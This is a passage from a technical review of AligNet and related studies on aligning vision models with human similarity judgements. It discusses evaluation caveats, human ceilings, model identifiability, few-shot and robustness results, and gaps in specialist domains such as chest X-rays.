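| Different superordinate categories (owl and truck) | +0.40 | −0.10 |

Both students bring the owl and the poodle closer, but the control pushes two golden retrievers apart. This can be consistent with the control's better scores on triplets from one category, because those scores depend on which dogs are closest to each other, not on how tightly all dogs cluster. The team looked at the same-category pairs on which the two students differed most, including golf carts, red pandas and tape players. They suspected that the control was separating pictures by superficial features, such as pixelation, style or whether the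 picture was in colour or black and white.

To test this, they searched each ImageNet category for the pair of images whose similarity was much higher in AligNet's ViT-B than in the control, and for the pair with the opposite pattern. They kept the 100 largest disagreements in each direction and asked 49 people to rate the similarity of all 200 pairs from 1 to 5. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that were more similar in AligNet than in the control. The ratings had a correlation of 0.641 with AligNet's similarities and −0.122 with the control's, but the correlation with the control was not significantly different from zero.

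The result clearly supports the human answers, but the design exaggerates the contrast. Participants rated similarity of meaning and were told to ignore superficial visual features, which the team thought the control was using. A question about overall likeness might have produced a smaller gap. Because the team picked pairs on which the models disagreed, a high correlation for one model also made a low correlation for the other very likely. The 200 pairs show which student is closer to people when the two differ sharply, but not how often they do. On ordinary triplets from one category, the human answers changed ViT-B's score by only 3 points.

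### Uncertainty and response times

Response times offer a test that is further removed from the training data, since the teacher was fitted only to choices. The team compared them with the entropy of a model's three probabilities, which is higher when the probabilities are more even:

H = −Σ q log q.

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11. The fitted toy model's probabilities for the lizard triplet, 0.16, 0.74 and 0.10, give an entropy of 0.75. Three equal probabilities give the maximum of 1.10.

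Before training, entropy was almost unrelated to response times on triplets from one category (correlations of 0.047 to 0.160), as it was on broad categories. The correlations were somewhat higher on class-boundary triplets (0.208 to 0.432). AligNet raised the correlation for every student and every type of triplet. On broad categories, the rise may be smaller than the main text's figures of about 0.5 suggest, because the supplement gives about 0.4.

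The control helped much less. AligNet students had significantly higher correlations than control students for every model and type of triplet, and in DINOv2 the control lowered all three correlations. The match with response times therefore probably comes largely from the human answers. However, entropy also depends on the scale of the similarities, so the doubt about the control's temperature applies here too.

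On broad categories, the students' entropies even seem to track response times more closely than people's own disagreement does (a correlation of about 0.33). This may be because the team estimated disagreement from only five answers per triplet, which makes it a coarse measure, while a model's entropy can take any value from 0 to 1.10.

### Scores above the human ceiling

AligNet students agree with the majority on 65.70% to 68.60% of triplets from three different categories, while people agree with it on 61.92%. The human figure is the leave-one-out ceiling, which compares each person with the majority of the other four. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead compare a model with the majority of everyone who judged the triplet, usually five people.

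Suppose again that 72% of people would choose the leaf, 20% the dog and 8% the lizard. A model that always chooses the leaf would match the majority of five people about 90% of the time, if a tie counts as half a match. The average person would match the majority of four others only 64% of the time. Comparing the model with four people instead of five would lower its score only to 86%, so most of the gap comes from people's differing views. The model can therefore outscore the average person by giving the most popular answer more reliably than a randomly chosen person would, even if it understands the pictures no better.

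Some models can exceed the ceiling without human judgements. The original ViT-L classifier scores 93.67% on class-boundary triplets, against 89.21% for people. On triplets from one category, the students score 58.93% to 62.92%, below the human 65.92%. The students have the easier test, so the real shortfall is probably larger. On THINGS, where researchers compare models with single answers, the best student reaches 62.54%, below the ceiling of 66.67%.

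### When different models reach the same score

AligNet also removes most of the differences between the models' scores. On THINGS, the scores originally span 16.4 points, from 34.84% to 51.24%, but only 3.1 points after AligNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the remaining differences in agreement are not statistically significant. But the control narrows the THINGS range almost as much, to 3.5 points, so a shared teacher is enough to make the scores converge. The human answers make more of a difference on broad categories, where the range is 21.9 points originally, 9.5 after the control and 2.9 after AligNet.

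Models also converge without a shared teacher. Avitan and Golan fitted a separate W to each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million THINGS answers. Before fitting, the correlations between the models' tables of distances were typically between 0.2 and 0.5. Afterwards the tables were much more alike, and all had moved closer to the table from VICE, the model that describes the objects directly from people's choices.

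This makes it hard to tell which model organises images most like a person does. Before fitting, a publicly available ViT-L/16 classifier (not the ViT-L that the AligNet team trained) agreed with people 53.70% of the time, and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 network did so 47.84% of the time. After fitting, they agreed 59.27% and 59.59% of the time. Either the two models contain much the same human-like information, or the fit is flexible enough to hide their differences.

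### Testing whether the best fit finds the right model

Since nobody knows the true structure behind people's answers, Avitan and Golan replaced the people with a model whose structure they did know. In each simulation, they:

1. took one of the 20 fitted models as the source, with its temperature set so that its answers were as variable as people's;
2. generated its answers to new random triplets, drawing each answer from the model's three probabilities;
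3. fitted all 20 original models to these answers from scratch, including the source;
4. tested the models on triplets of held-out images and checked whether the source predicted the answers best.

If a source gives the leaf a 74% chance of being the odd one out, for example, its answer will still be the dog or the lizard about one time in four. The other models then learn from answers that are roughly as noisy as real ones. Avitan and Golan used 18 dataset sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets, and ran 600 simulations at each size, or 10,800 in all.

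Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. The best-fitting model was the source in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, and in fewer than half with 100,000. The rate levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million triplets. Adding ten models, most of them trained on images and text, lowered it to about 70%. With this larger set of models, the best-fitting model had the same broad type of training as the source (labels, images alone, or images with text) only 73.7% of the time.

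The mistakes were systematic. CLIP ResNet-50 often ranked first when another model had produced the answers, while four of the 20 models ranked worse than second on average on their own answers. Differences in the number of weights don't seem to be the cause, because reducing every model to 500 features, which made W the same size for all of them, didn't help.

Avitan and Golan then looked for properties that predicted how far a source would beat each rival. One was how much the original fit to human judgements had changed a model's distances, measured as one minus the correlation between its distance tables before and after the fit. Sources that had changed more were harder to identify, and rivals that had changed more were easier to beat. The change was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.55 for EfficientNet B7, a classifier that the procedure often failed to identify.

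This is probably because every source has already been fitted to people, so its answers resemble human ones. CLIP ResNet-50 starts close to human similarity judgements and needs only a small adjustment to reproduce the answers. EfficientNet B7 has to relearn a large transformation from noisy answers, while the penalty on W discourages changes to its original similarities. It can therefore do worse than CLIP ResNet-50 even on answers generated by its own fitted version.

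Sources were also harder to identify if their fitted representations spread over many dimensions. Avitan and Golan measured this by effective dimensionality,

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction of the representation. Three equal variances give an ED of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. After fitting, the ED was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet B7. This second result is less secure, because it was no longer significant when the researchers used another measure of dimensionality. The effect of the change in distances remained.

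Restricting W, for instance to one weight per feature, made sources easier to identify but lowered the models' agreement with people. Researchers who choose a method only for its accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that is poor at telling models apart.

The study shows that the model that best predicts people after a flexible fit may not be the one most like them. SigLIP-So400m, SigLIP ViT-B and CapPa all score between 61% and 62% on THINGS after fitting, so their order is very weak evidence of which is the most human-like. Finding the most human-like model is also harder than the simulated problem, because the human mind is not among the candidates. Still, a rate near 80% is far above chance, so accuracy after fitting is some evidence of similarity to people. The exact rate depends on the models compared, and Avitan and Golan tested only the THINGS task. Large gaps, such as the 17 points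 between the fitted SigLIP-So400m and ViT-L in the AligNet paper, may still be meaningful.

None of this makes the training less useful. A teacher that predicts people's answers to new pictures can supply good labels even if it arrives at its predictions differently from people, and a student's accuracy on a practical task doesn't depend on which model most resembles a person. The unaligned-teacher control also avoids the problem, because it starts from the same student each time and changes only the teacher.

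To identify human-like models, Avitan and Golan recommend testing on new kinds of images, limiting what the fit can change, and choosing images on which the candidate models disagree. The AligNet team's 200 pairs are a small example of the last approach, with two candidates and a clear winner. Random triplets are much less efficient because well-fitted models already give the same answer on most of them.

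## Testing the student on other tasks

A model that agrees more closely with people isn't necessarily more useful. Someone who builds a bird classifier on a student's representations mainly wants it to recognise more birds. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also tested their students on image classification, with very few training examples or with test pictures that differ from the training pictures.

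### Linear probes and one-shot classification

A linear probe tests what a model's representations already contain. Researchers freeze the model and train only a simple classifier on top, which gives each class c the score

s_c = w_c · x + b_c

and picks the class with the highest score. Here x is the picture's representation, and the probe learns only the weights w_c and the constants b_c. It can't compute new features from the picture, so it does well only if the model has already separated the classes.

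With hundreds of examples per class, a probe can learn to ignore misleading features. In one-shot classification, the probe gets only one labelled picture per class, so it depends much more on which pictures the model places close together. Suppose the labelled pictures are a dog for "animal" and a leaf for "plant", and the new picture is a lizard. The first toy model represented the lizard as (4, 2), the dog as (1, 3) and the leaf as (5, 0). A simple one-shot classifier scales each labelled picture's vector to length 1 and uses the result as the weights for that class. The lizard then scores 3.16 for "animal" and 4.00 for "plant", so the classifier wrongly labels it a plant. If training halves the surface number and multiplies the animal number by 1.8, as in the teacher's fit, the scores become 3.77 and 2.00, and the classifier correctly labels the lizard an animal.

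The AligNet team tested four models on each of ten datasets, which included birds, flowers, textures, scenes and types of land use. One-shot accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. The largest increase was 2.7-fold, for DINOv2 on a dataset of pets. If each case had been equally likely to improve or not, the probability of at least 32 improvements would have been about 1 in 11,000. The cases aren't independent, because all the students learned from the same teacher, but the team also reports that the overall gain is statistically significant.

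The eight cases in which accuracy fell appear only as points in a figure, not by name in the main text. So anyone using an AligNet student for one kind of picture should first compare it with the original model on that kind of picture.

The gain on pets is surprising because the task is to tell breeds apart. THINGS contains almost no comparisons between breeds, and fine-tuning moved dogs of different breeds closer together. DINOv2 probably learned the breeds from the teacher's original training on captions. This would fit the unaligned-teacher control, in which most of the one-shot improvement came from the teacher and the distillation method.

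Training on ImageNet images alone can't explain the gains either. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that DINOv1 and the ViT-B classifier had already been trained on ImageNet, and their one-shot accuracy on it still improved.

The team also infers from earlier results that AligNet would work well with other few-shot methods. Adding gLocal to Tip-Adapter, a few-shot method for image–text models, had improved performance on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by 6.29% to 18.72%. AligNet students agree with people better than linearly fitted models do, so the team reasons that the students should improve Tip-Adapter too. That is plausible, but better agreement with people doesn't always bring better few-shot accuracy.

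### New breeds of dog

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the pictures a classifier learned from and those it is later tested on. BREEDS, the set of four tests mentioned with the control, deliberately creates such a shift. For example, a probe that learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers has to recognise poodles. It succeeds if the model's representations contain something that dogs of all breeds share.

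AligNet improved every model on all four tests. Models that started weaker generally gained more, and SigLIP-So400m, the strongest at the start, gained the least. Among the ImageNet classifiers, the smallest was originally the best and the largest the worst, and fine-tuning reversed this order.

The ViT-B that the team trained from random weights on AligNet alone did as well as the pretrained students on two of the BREEDS tests, Entity-13 and Entity-30, and slightly worse on the other two. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was less than half that of SigLIP ViT-B, and it also did much worse on the altered versions of ImageNet described below. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that BREEDS is closely related to what models learn from AligNet, while the other tasks need pretraining.

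BREEDS and AligNet both take their pictures from ImageNet. The probe is never trained on labelled poodles, but the student has probably seen many during fine-tuning, in triplets that pulled dogs of all breeds together. The results are therefore good evidence that AligNet groups ImageNet's categories usefully, but much weaker evidence about objects missing from its triplets. Repeating the fine-tuning without the test breeds in the triplets would test whether the results hold for such objects.

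### Harder versions of ImageNet

The team also trained probes on ImageNet and tested them on several ImageNet variants. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points across all models and variants. The table gives the average gain for four of the variants.

| Variant | What differs from the original test set | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ReaL | corrected labels | 1.5 |
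| ImageNet-A | photographs that models tend to get wrong and people get right | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | noise, blur and other corruption | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | sketches, sculptures and other renditions | 1.4 |

ImageNet-A accounts for much of the overall figure, since the other three gains average only about 1.6 points. All the models in the main comparison improved on it, by up to 9.5 points, and CapPa's accuracy rose 1.6-fold. On corrupted pictures and renditions, the SigLIP models got slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that AligNet gives models clearer concepts, which doesn't help when corruption or artistic style causes the mistake. Their explanation seems reasonable, because the triplets contain ordinary ImageNet photographs and the labels mostly reflect what the objects are.

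The team says these improvements are comparable to those of the best methods designed for robustness, based on a comparison with a 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues. All the models below use the ViT-B architecture, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | ReaL | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.6 | 80.9 | 11.3 | 32.8 |
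| Adversarial training (pictures altered to fool the model) | 60.4 | 80.6 | 8.8 | 50.7 |
| Masked autoencoder (filling in hidden parts of pictures) | 73.1 | 88.1 | 37.4 | 49.8 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| Classifier with AligNet | 65.4 | 83.6 | 15.2 | 40.2 |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 73.3 | 87.0 | 37.0 | 81.4 |

The classifier with AligNet beats adversarial training in three columns and loses clearly in the fourth. It loses to the masked autoencoder in all four, and it still gets about 85% of ImageNet-A wrong. SigLIP with AligNet has the best score on renditions, but AligNet can't be the reason, because SigLIP's score there fell slightly during fine-tuning.

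The first four rows come from the survey and the last two from the AligNet team, so the comparison also mixes two sets of models and test procedures. This matters most for ImageNet-C, which the table leaves out and on which the ordinary classifier scores 34.3% and the one with AligNet 72.3%. A gain of 38 points would be hard to reconcile with the average gain of 1.8 that the team found when it compared its models before and after fine-tuning, so the two groups probably scored ImageNet-C differently.

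### Training on judgements of appearance

A year before AligNet appeared in *Nature*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim, in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* They used LoRA to tune several models directly on the NIGHTS triplets, then tested them on tasks well beyond classification. One of the models, SynCLR, had already learned from generated pictures, so if it improved too, the generated pictures in NIGHTS were probably not the cause of the improvement.

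Two of the tasks, segmentation and depth estimation, need information about each part of a picture. A Vision Transformer computes one list of numbers for the whole picture and one for each small patch. NIGHTS has judgements only about whole pictures. To make each judgement adjust the patch lists too, the researchers averaged those lists, joined the result to the whole-picture list, and trained on the combined list with DreamSim's loss.

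In segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to which kind of object. The usual score divides the overlap between the marked area and the true area by the total area they cover together. If a model marks 100 pixels as dog, the dog covers 120, and 80 pixels are in both areas, the score is 80 / 140 = 0.57. The table gives average scores for two models before and after tuning.

| | DINO: original | DINO: tuned | DINOv2: original | DINOv2: tuned |
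|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| ADE20k | 0.342 | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.418 |
| Cityscapes | 0.562 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.528 |
| COCO | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| DAVIS2017 | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.794 | 0.810 |

DINO improved on every dataset, but DINOv2 got worse on the three that had already been used in its pretraining. Sundaram and colleagues note that tuning on other pictures may shift a model away from data it already handles well. The pattern was similar in depth estimation, where the tuned models did better in 27 of 36 comparisons, 17 of 18 for DINO but only 10 of 18 for DINOv2.

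The most consistent gains were in counting. The researchers predicted the number of objects in a picture from the pictures with the most similar representations, and the tuned models did better in 35 of 36 comparisons across six models and three datasets. They suspect that this comes from NIGHTS, since many of its triplets contain pictures with different numbers of objects. Tuned models were also better at finding specific objects in a collection, and at choosing examples for OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about pictures. OpenFlamingo classified a new picture more accurately when given the three labelled pictures that a tuned model rated most similar to it, even for medical images and scenes from a computer game.

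But tuning on NIGHTS made the models worse at classifying natural photographs, which is where AligNet mostly helped. Sundaram and colleagues didn't mention this drop in the abstract of their October 2024 preprint, but they did in the conference version's. The difference from AligNet makes sense, because NIGHTS answers depend on pose, layout and number, while THINGS answers depend mostly on category. In both cases, the tasks that improve tend to use the distinctions people made when judging similarity.

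Sundaram and colleagues also compared NIGHTS with judgements about small changes to pixels and judgements about broad meaning, and found that training on NIGHTS improved performance on other tasks the most. This comparison probably understates what judgements about meaning can do, because it relied on direct training. The AligNet team found that direct training on THINGS almost always lowered one-shot accuracy, but that the same answers didn't lower it when they reached the student through a teacher.

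Later studies have taken up the idea for purposes other than classification. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports a benefit in identifying images from recordings of brain activity. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) test whether people can understand a model's individual features well enough to predict where a feature will respond in a new picture, after seeing what it responds to in others. Foundation models and models trained without labels did worse on this test than classifiers trained with labels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds a strong correlation between the interpretability of vision models and their agreement with people on broad similarity. A correlation across existing models can't show that training on human judgements would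 make a model easier to understand, but it would be worth testing this by comparing AligNet's students with their original versions, which are available.

### Does agreement with people help few-shot learning?

People chose the classes in these datasets, so a model that groups pictures as people do should need fewer examples to learn them. But Sucholutsky and Griffiths argued in 2023 that both very high and very low agreement with people can help few-shot learning.

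A question with two answers shows how this is possible. Suppose people must say whether the lizard is more like the dog or the leaf, and over many such questions both options are equally common. If a model gives people's answer with probability a, each of its answers provides

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about theirs. For a model that agrees 90% of the time, this is 0.53 bits. For a model that agrees 10% of the time, it is also 0.53, because reversing its answers makes them right 90% of the time, and a few labelled examples are enough to discover that they need reversing. A model that agrees half the time provides no information at all.

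The vision models in the AligNet paper don't reach the low end of agreement, since even the worst of them start at about chance on THINGS. For such models, the only relevant part of the argument is that more agreement should help. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites Sucholutsky and Griffiths for this part.

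AligNet's results only partly support the idea that matching human similarity judgements improves few-shot learning. The classifiers' agreement with people on THINGS started near chance and rose, as did their few-shot accuracy. But the model trained from random weights agreed with people on THINGS almost as well as the pretrained students and still learned poorly from one example, so high agreement isn't enough. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, since SigLIP-So400m originally agreed with people less often than DINOv2 did, yet was the strongest original model on BREEDS. What a model learned in pretraining seems to matter more for these tasks than how closely its raw similarities match people's.

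### Do stronger models still benefit?

Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned three image–text models of increasing strength on AligNet, namely CLIP, SigLIP and the newer SigLIP2. CLIP generally gained more than SigLIP but still finished below it. SigLIP2 gained less than SigLIP. It improved in most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests, but fine-tuning had a negligible or harmful effect on its results for the ImageNet variants.

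One explanation is that better pretraining already provides much of what AligNet adds. A strong model also makes fewer errors, so the same proportional reduction in errors produces a smaller gain in points. The teacher may also limit the gain, because it is a version of SigLIP, and SigLIP2 may have had little to learn from an older model of the same family. Using the largest SigLIP2 as the teacher, as the team suggests, would help to distinguish these explanations. If SigLIP2 students then gained as much as SigLIP students do now, the judgements would still be useful for strong models. The decline from DINO to DINOv2 in the NIGHTS experiments happened without any teacher, which favours the first explanation, although DINOv2's prior exposure to some of the test datasets complicates this evidence.

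Pretraining that makes models more accurate doesn't necessarily make them agree more with people. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared Vision Transformers with people's judgements of distorted pictures. Larger models, longer training, stronger regularisation and more varied alterations of the training pictures usually raise classification accuracy, but in this study they all lowered agreement with people. The study covered visible distortions, not the meaning of objects. For objects, Mahner and colleagues found that many vision models share certain dimensions that help predict human judgements, but neither a model's size nor its performance explained whether it had them. Most of their 162 models came from an earlier study, so this is weak evidence about the newest ones.

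More recent measurements point to the weakness that AligNet is meant to correct. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested vision foundation models on THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS, and the models generally agreed less with people on broad similarity. Some of that gap could come from the datasets, since scores on NIGHTS and THINGS aren't directly comparable. The sample of models also seems to be small, since correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 in the same analysis have p-values above 0.5.

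Multimodal language models may be getting closer to human similarity judgements by other means. On Levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the majority on 55.0% of triplets from three categories, 58.8% of those from one category and 89.2% of class-boundary triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on all three. Its largest gain, about 6 points, was on triplets from three categories, where it agreed with the majority almost as often as a single person does, but less often than AligNet's students. The case for further training on similarity judgements is weaker for an application that can ask a multimodal model which picture is the odd one out than for one that feeds a vision model's representations directly into a search engine or classifier.

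For text, Muttenthaler and colleagues expect a similar weakness in global structure, because language models learn mainly to tell apart words that are likely to come next. Studdiford and colleagues provide some evidence on what helps. They asked 77 open-weight language models, with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters, questions such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. The questions covered 128 objects from THINGS. The researchers wanted to place each object in a space of 30 dimensions, for which theory suggests about

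128 × 30 × log₂ 128 = 26,880

answers, and they collected 35,000 from each model. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's points to fit the human ones as closely as possible and measured how much of the variation in the human points the model explained.

Models trained to follow instructions came significantly closer to people than models without this training. Neither the number of parameters nor pretraining on images as well as text had much influence. So making language models larger may not bring them much closer to human similarity judgements. But part of the advantage of instruction training could come from the test itself, because a model that handles the question badly will give noisy answers even if it represents lions, banjos and cars much as people do.

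No standard benchmark fully accounted for the differences in how closely the same models agreed with people. Scores on BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, tracked this agreement better than scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. A developer who wants a language model's similarity judgements to match people's therefore has to measure the match directly, even if the model does well on other tests.

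## Finding where the judgements do not cover the task

A model that matches people's similarity judgements of everyday objects may not match them on X-rays, or even on breeds of dog. The THINGS judgements that AligNet is based on mostly compare broad categories, and they come from people recruited online. Anyone working with other kinds of images, finer distinctions or specialist users needs to know whether the trained model also agrees with people in that setting. Classification accuracy doesn't show this, because a linear probe can classify well using a feature that barely affects the model's similarities.

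### What a coarse fit does to fine distinctions

A linear fit to THINGS can improve a model on the judged triplets and damage it elsewhere, which a test on THINGS alone would not reveal. The fit raised the small classifier ViT-S's agreement with people from 39.28% to 50.01% on THINGS. On Levels, however, agreement fell from 51.30% to 43.41% for triplets from one category and from 92.23% to 85.31% for class-boundary triplets. Class-boundary triplets are the easiest type, and the fitted model disagreed with the majority answer on them almost twice as often as before. If the three types are equally common in Levels, each has nearly 10,000 triplets, and sampling error is only about one percentage point.

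The linear fit lowered the scores of five of the seven students on triplets from one category, with ViT-S the most extreme case. The exceptions were CapPa and SigLIP ViT-B, the two models trained with text. The table shows the percentage agreement with the majority that Muttenthaler and colleagues report for class-boundary triplets.

| | Original | Linear fit | Control | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
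| ViT-S (small classifier) | 92.23 | 85.31 | 92.64 | 93.80 |
| ViT-B (classifier) | 88.73 | 93.31 | 91.68 | 93.99 |
| ViT-L (larger classifier) | 93.67 | 93.31 | 93.18 | 94.24 |
| CapPa (image captioning) | 70.37 | 87.92 | 90.85 | 93.09 |
| DINOv1 (unlabelled images) | 90.09 | 88.84 | 92.39 | 94.03 |
| DINOv2 (unlabelled images) | 89.74 | 90.13 | 88.46 | 93.45 |
| SigLIP ViT-B (images and captions) | 81.96 | 91.32 | 90.81 | 93.75 |

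CapPa and SigLIP ViT-B also gained the most from the linear fit here. Learning from captions may have given them features that already match the distinctions people make, which would let the fit reweight them without merging much else.

The full AligNet procedure caused no such losses. It raised the scores of all seven students on class-boundary triplets. On triplets from one category, it raised six students' scores and left DINOv1's unchanged, because the human answers offset the loss from copying the teacher.

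These results are reassuring about finer levels of detail, but they don't extend to other kinds of picture, because Levels and AligNet both use ImageNet photographs. AligNet's training triplets also resemble the class-boundary type, so the gains in the table are the ones we would most expect.

### Categories that THINGS barely covers

The similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected show that AligNet's gains did not extend to all everyday objects. AligNet significantly improved every model's agreement with people on animals, automobiles and the mixed set of pictures. For fruits, furniture and vegetables, there was no clear difference between the original models, the linear fits, the control and AligNet. Averaging over the five single-category sets makes this difference hard to see. SigLIP ViT-B's average correlation with people rose from 0.329 to 0.484, which could suggest that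 it had improved on fruit as well.

Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect the cause is that THINGS has more concepts related to animals and automobiles than to the other three categories. Random sampling makes such an imbalance much worse, because the number of triplets that fall entirely within a category grows roughly with the cube of its size. Suppose 180 of the 1,854 objects were animals and 30 were furniture. Among 4.7 million random triplets, about 4,200 would compare three animals, but only about 18 would compare three pieces of furniture.

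This explanation is plausible, but ImageNet also contains many animals, so the students may have improved on animals partly because they saw more of them during distillation. Comparing the linear fits category by category would help separate the two causes, since those fits use THINGS and no ImageNet triplets. The furniture ratings are learnable, since the weights that Peterson and colleagues fitted to them improved a model's similarities even for new pictures of furniture. Judgements of everything else apparently did little for the furniture similarities.

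### Distorted image patches

The AligNet team also tested its student models on BAPPS, a collection of human judgements about small image patches after distortion or processing such as deblurring. What the images depict hardly matters in this task. Scores changed very little, by between −0.92 and +1.80 percentage points across five models and six kinds of patch, and only three of the 30 changed by more than one point. Most models improved slightly. DINOv1 got significantly worse on distorted patches and better on processed ones, while DINOv2 didn't change significantly on either.

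The team concludes that AligNet does no dramatic harm to judgements of this kind. That is fair for the layers it tested, but it followed the original BAPPS study in using only the first five of each network's twelve layers, which fine-tuning changes least. A search engine or classifier normally uses the final representation, and AligNet could have made that less sensitive to blur or noise without affecting these scores. Running BAPPS on the final layer would test this.

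The choice of layer matters for abstract shapes too. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks matched people best at their final layer, but Vision Transformers trained on images and text matched them best in their middle layers. A low score at the final layer may therefore mean that the relevant structure is in another layer.

### Specialised images and specialist judges

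Chest X-rays are the clearest example of a domain where ordinary similarities fail. For *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked a radiologist to choose, in each of 300 triplets, which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a reference. A second radiologist judged 100 of the triplets and made the same choice in 73. The researchers compared the first radiologist's choices with the cosine distances in 18 public models, including general models such as DINOv2 and medical ones such as MedGemma. The models agreed with the radiologist between 42.7% and 51.3% of the time, and none did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

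Training on medical labels didn't help either. Seven models trained to recognise 13 chest findings scored between 44.2% and 52.2% on the triplets available for testing them. The public models did no better on the 77 triplets in which only one candidate shared a labelled finding with the reference. The labels matched the first radiologist's own reading in only 74% of 480 checks, but this disagreement seems too small to explain scores at chance.

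The representations probably contain the information, but it has little influence on the distances. Linear classifiers trained on representations from the same 18 models detected the findings moderately well, scoring 0.725 to 0.794, where guessing scores 0.5. On another set of X-rays, linear classifiers also identified the scanner's manufacturer 86% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one. Differences in equipment may therefore affect the raw similarities more than clinical differences do. CapPa's raw similarities for everyday objects were also poor, but a linear fit improved them greatly, so fitting a W to radiologists' answers would be worth trying.

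Results for satellite and aerial images are more mixed. In *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (Underwood, Bosch and colleagues, 2026), three researchers with remote-sensing experience chose which of two computer-generated images was closer to a real one. The table compares their majority choices with three measures. DreamSim learned from people's judgements of ordinary generated pictures, while the other two use no human judgements. MS-SSIM is an older measure of local image structure, and RSPD is the team's own, based on a model trained on satellite and aerial images. Each row covers 300 triplets, and the figures are percentages.

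| | All three experts agreed | DreamSim | MS-SSIM | RSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened aerial images | 55.0 | 69.7 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Sharpened satellite images | 74.7 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Radar images converted to ordinary ones | 84.7 | 51.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |

DreamSim transfers well to one of these tasks and not at all to another, although the experts agreed with each other most on the task where it failed. The radar row needs some caution because all its triplets compare the same two conversion systems. If the experts nearly always preferred one system, a measure could score 95% just by favouring that system's output. Still, the row shows that a measure trained on human judgements of one kind of picture can do worse on another kind than a simple measure that uses no human data.

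Neither study tested a model fitted to THINGS, and such a test is hard to find for any specialised domain. The AligNet paper reports no separate comparison with people's similarity judgements of faces or scenes, or with any specialist's judgements. Its classification tests include scenes and types of land use, but they measure classification accuracy rather than agreement with people's similarity judgements. It is unknown whether AligNet's student models agree with a radiologist any better than the original models do.

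Collecting answers from the general public wouldn't necessarily fill these gaps. In *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task*, expert physicians more often matched patients by underlying diagnosis or treatment needs, while novices tended to match them by surface features. That study didn't use similarity judgements of medical images, but *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* also found a gap between experts and novices. Radiologists did much better than chance at classifying X-rays they saw for a fifth of a second, while medical students were guessing. The students might have done better with more time. Even so, a teacher fitted to lay answers about X-rays could easily learn a consistent notion of similarity that has little to do with disease.

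More specific questions may make specialists' answers more consistent. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) takes its pairs from medical articles that cite each other. A medical physicist and a resident physician rated 163 of the pairs for whether the type of scan, the part of the body and the diagnosis matched. Their overall ratings agreed for 92.6% of pairs before discussion, and they finally accepted 147 pairs as matches. But they could read the articles' titles and abstracts, so their ratings don't measure visual similarity, and their agreement isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' 73%.

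### A coverage test for a new domain

Researchers can look for gaps before training any students by leaving a whole category out of the teacher's fit. To test animals, for example, they would remove every THINGS triplet that contains an animal, fit VICE and W to the rest, and test the teacher on the all-animal triplets. This is a harder test than holding out random objects, because a random split may put a lizard in the test set but leave a gecko in the training set. If a tenth of the objects were animals, 73% of the 4.7 million triplets would remain for fitting, and about 4,700 would contain only animals.

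If the teacher agrees with people on the held-out animals better than the unfitted model does, the fit carries over to at least one category that was left out of the fitting. If it doesn't, the teacher's labels for a new domain probably come from pretraining alone. Success on animals is only weak evidence that the fit would carry over to X-rays, because the animal images are still photographs of everyday things.

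A few hundred judgements from the new domain are a more direct test. Each triplet should contain similar items that the application has to tell apart, such as three related species for a bird guide. Easy triplets are useful for checking that annotators are paying attention, but they don't distinguish between models. On a set that Underwood and colleagues chose for its obvious answers, every measure scored between 94% and 98%.

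The number of triplets, n, determines how precisely researchers can measure a model's rate of agreement, p. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 400 triplets and 60% agreement, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.048, or about 5 percentage points. The margin is about 10 points with 100 triplets and 2.4 with 1,600. Dividing 400 triplets equally among five kinds of bird leaves 80 for each, with a margin of about 11 points, so researchers should decide beforehand which groups need separate results. The formula assumes that the triplets are independent, which is roughly true if each has its own pictures. If the same 30 pictures recur across triplets, the real uncertainty is larger.

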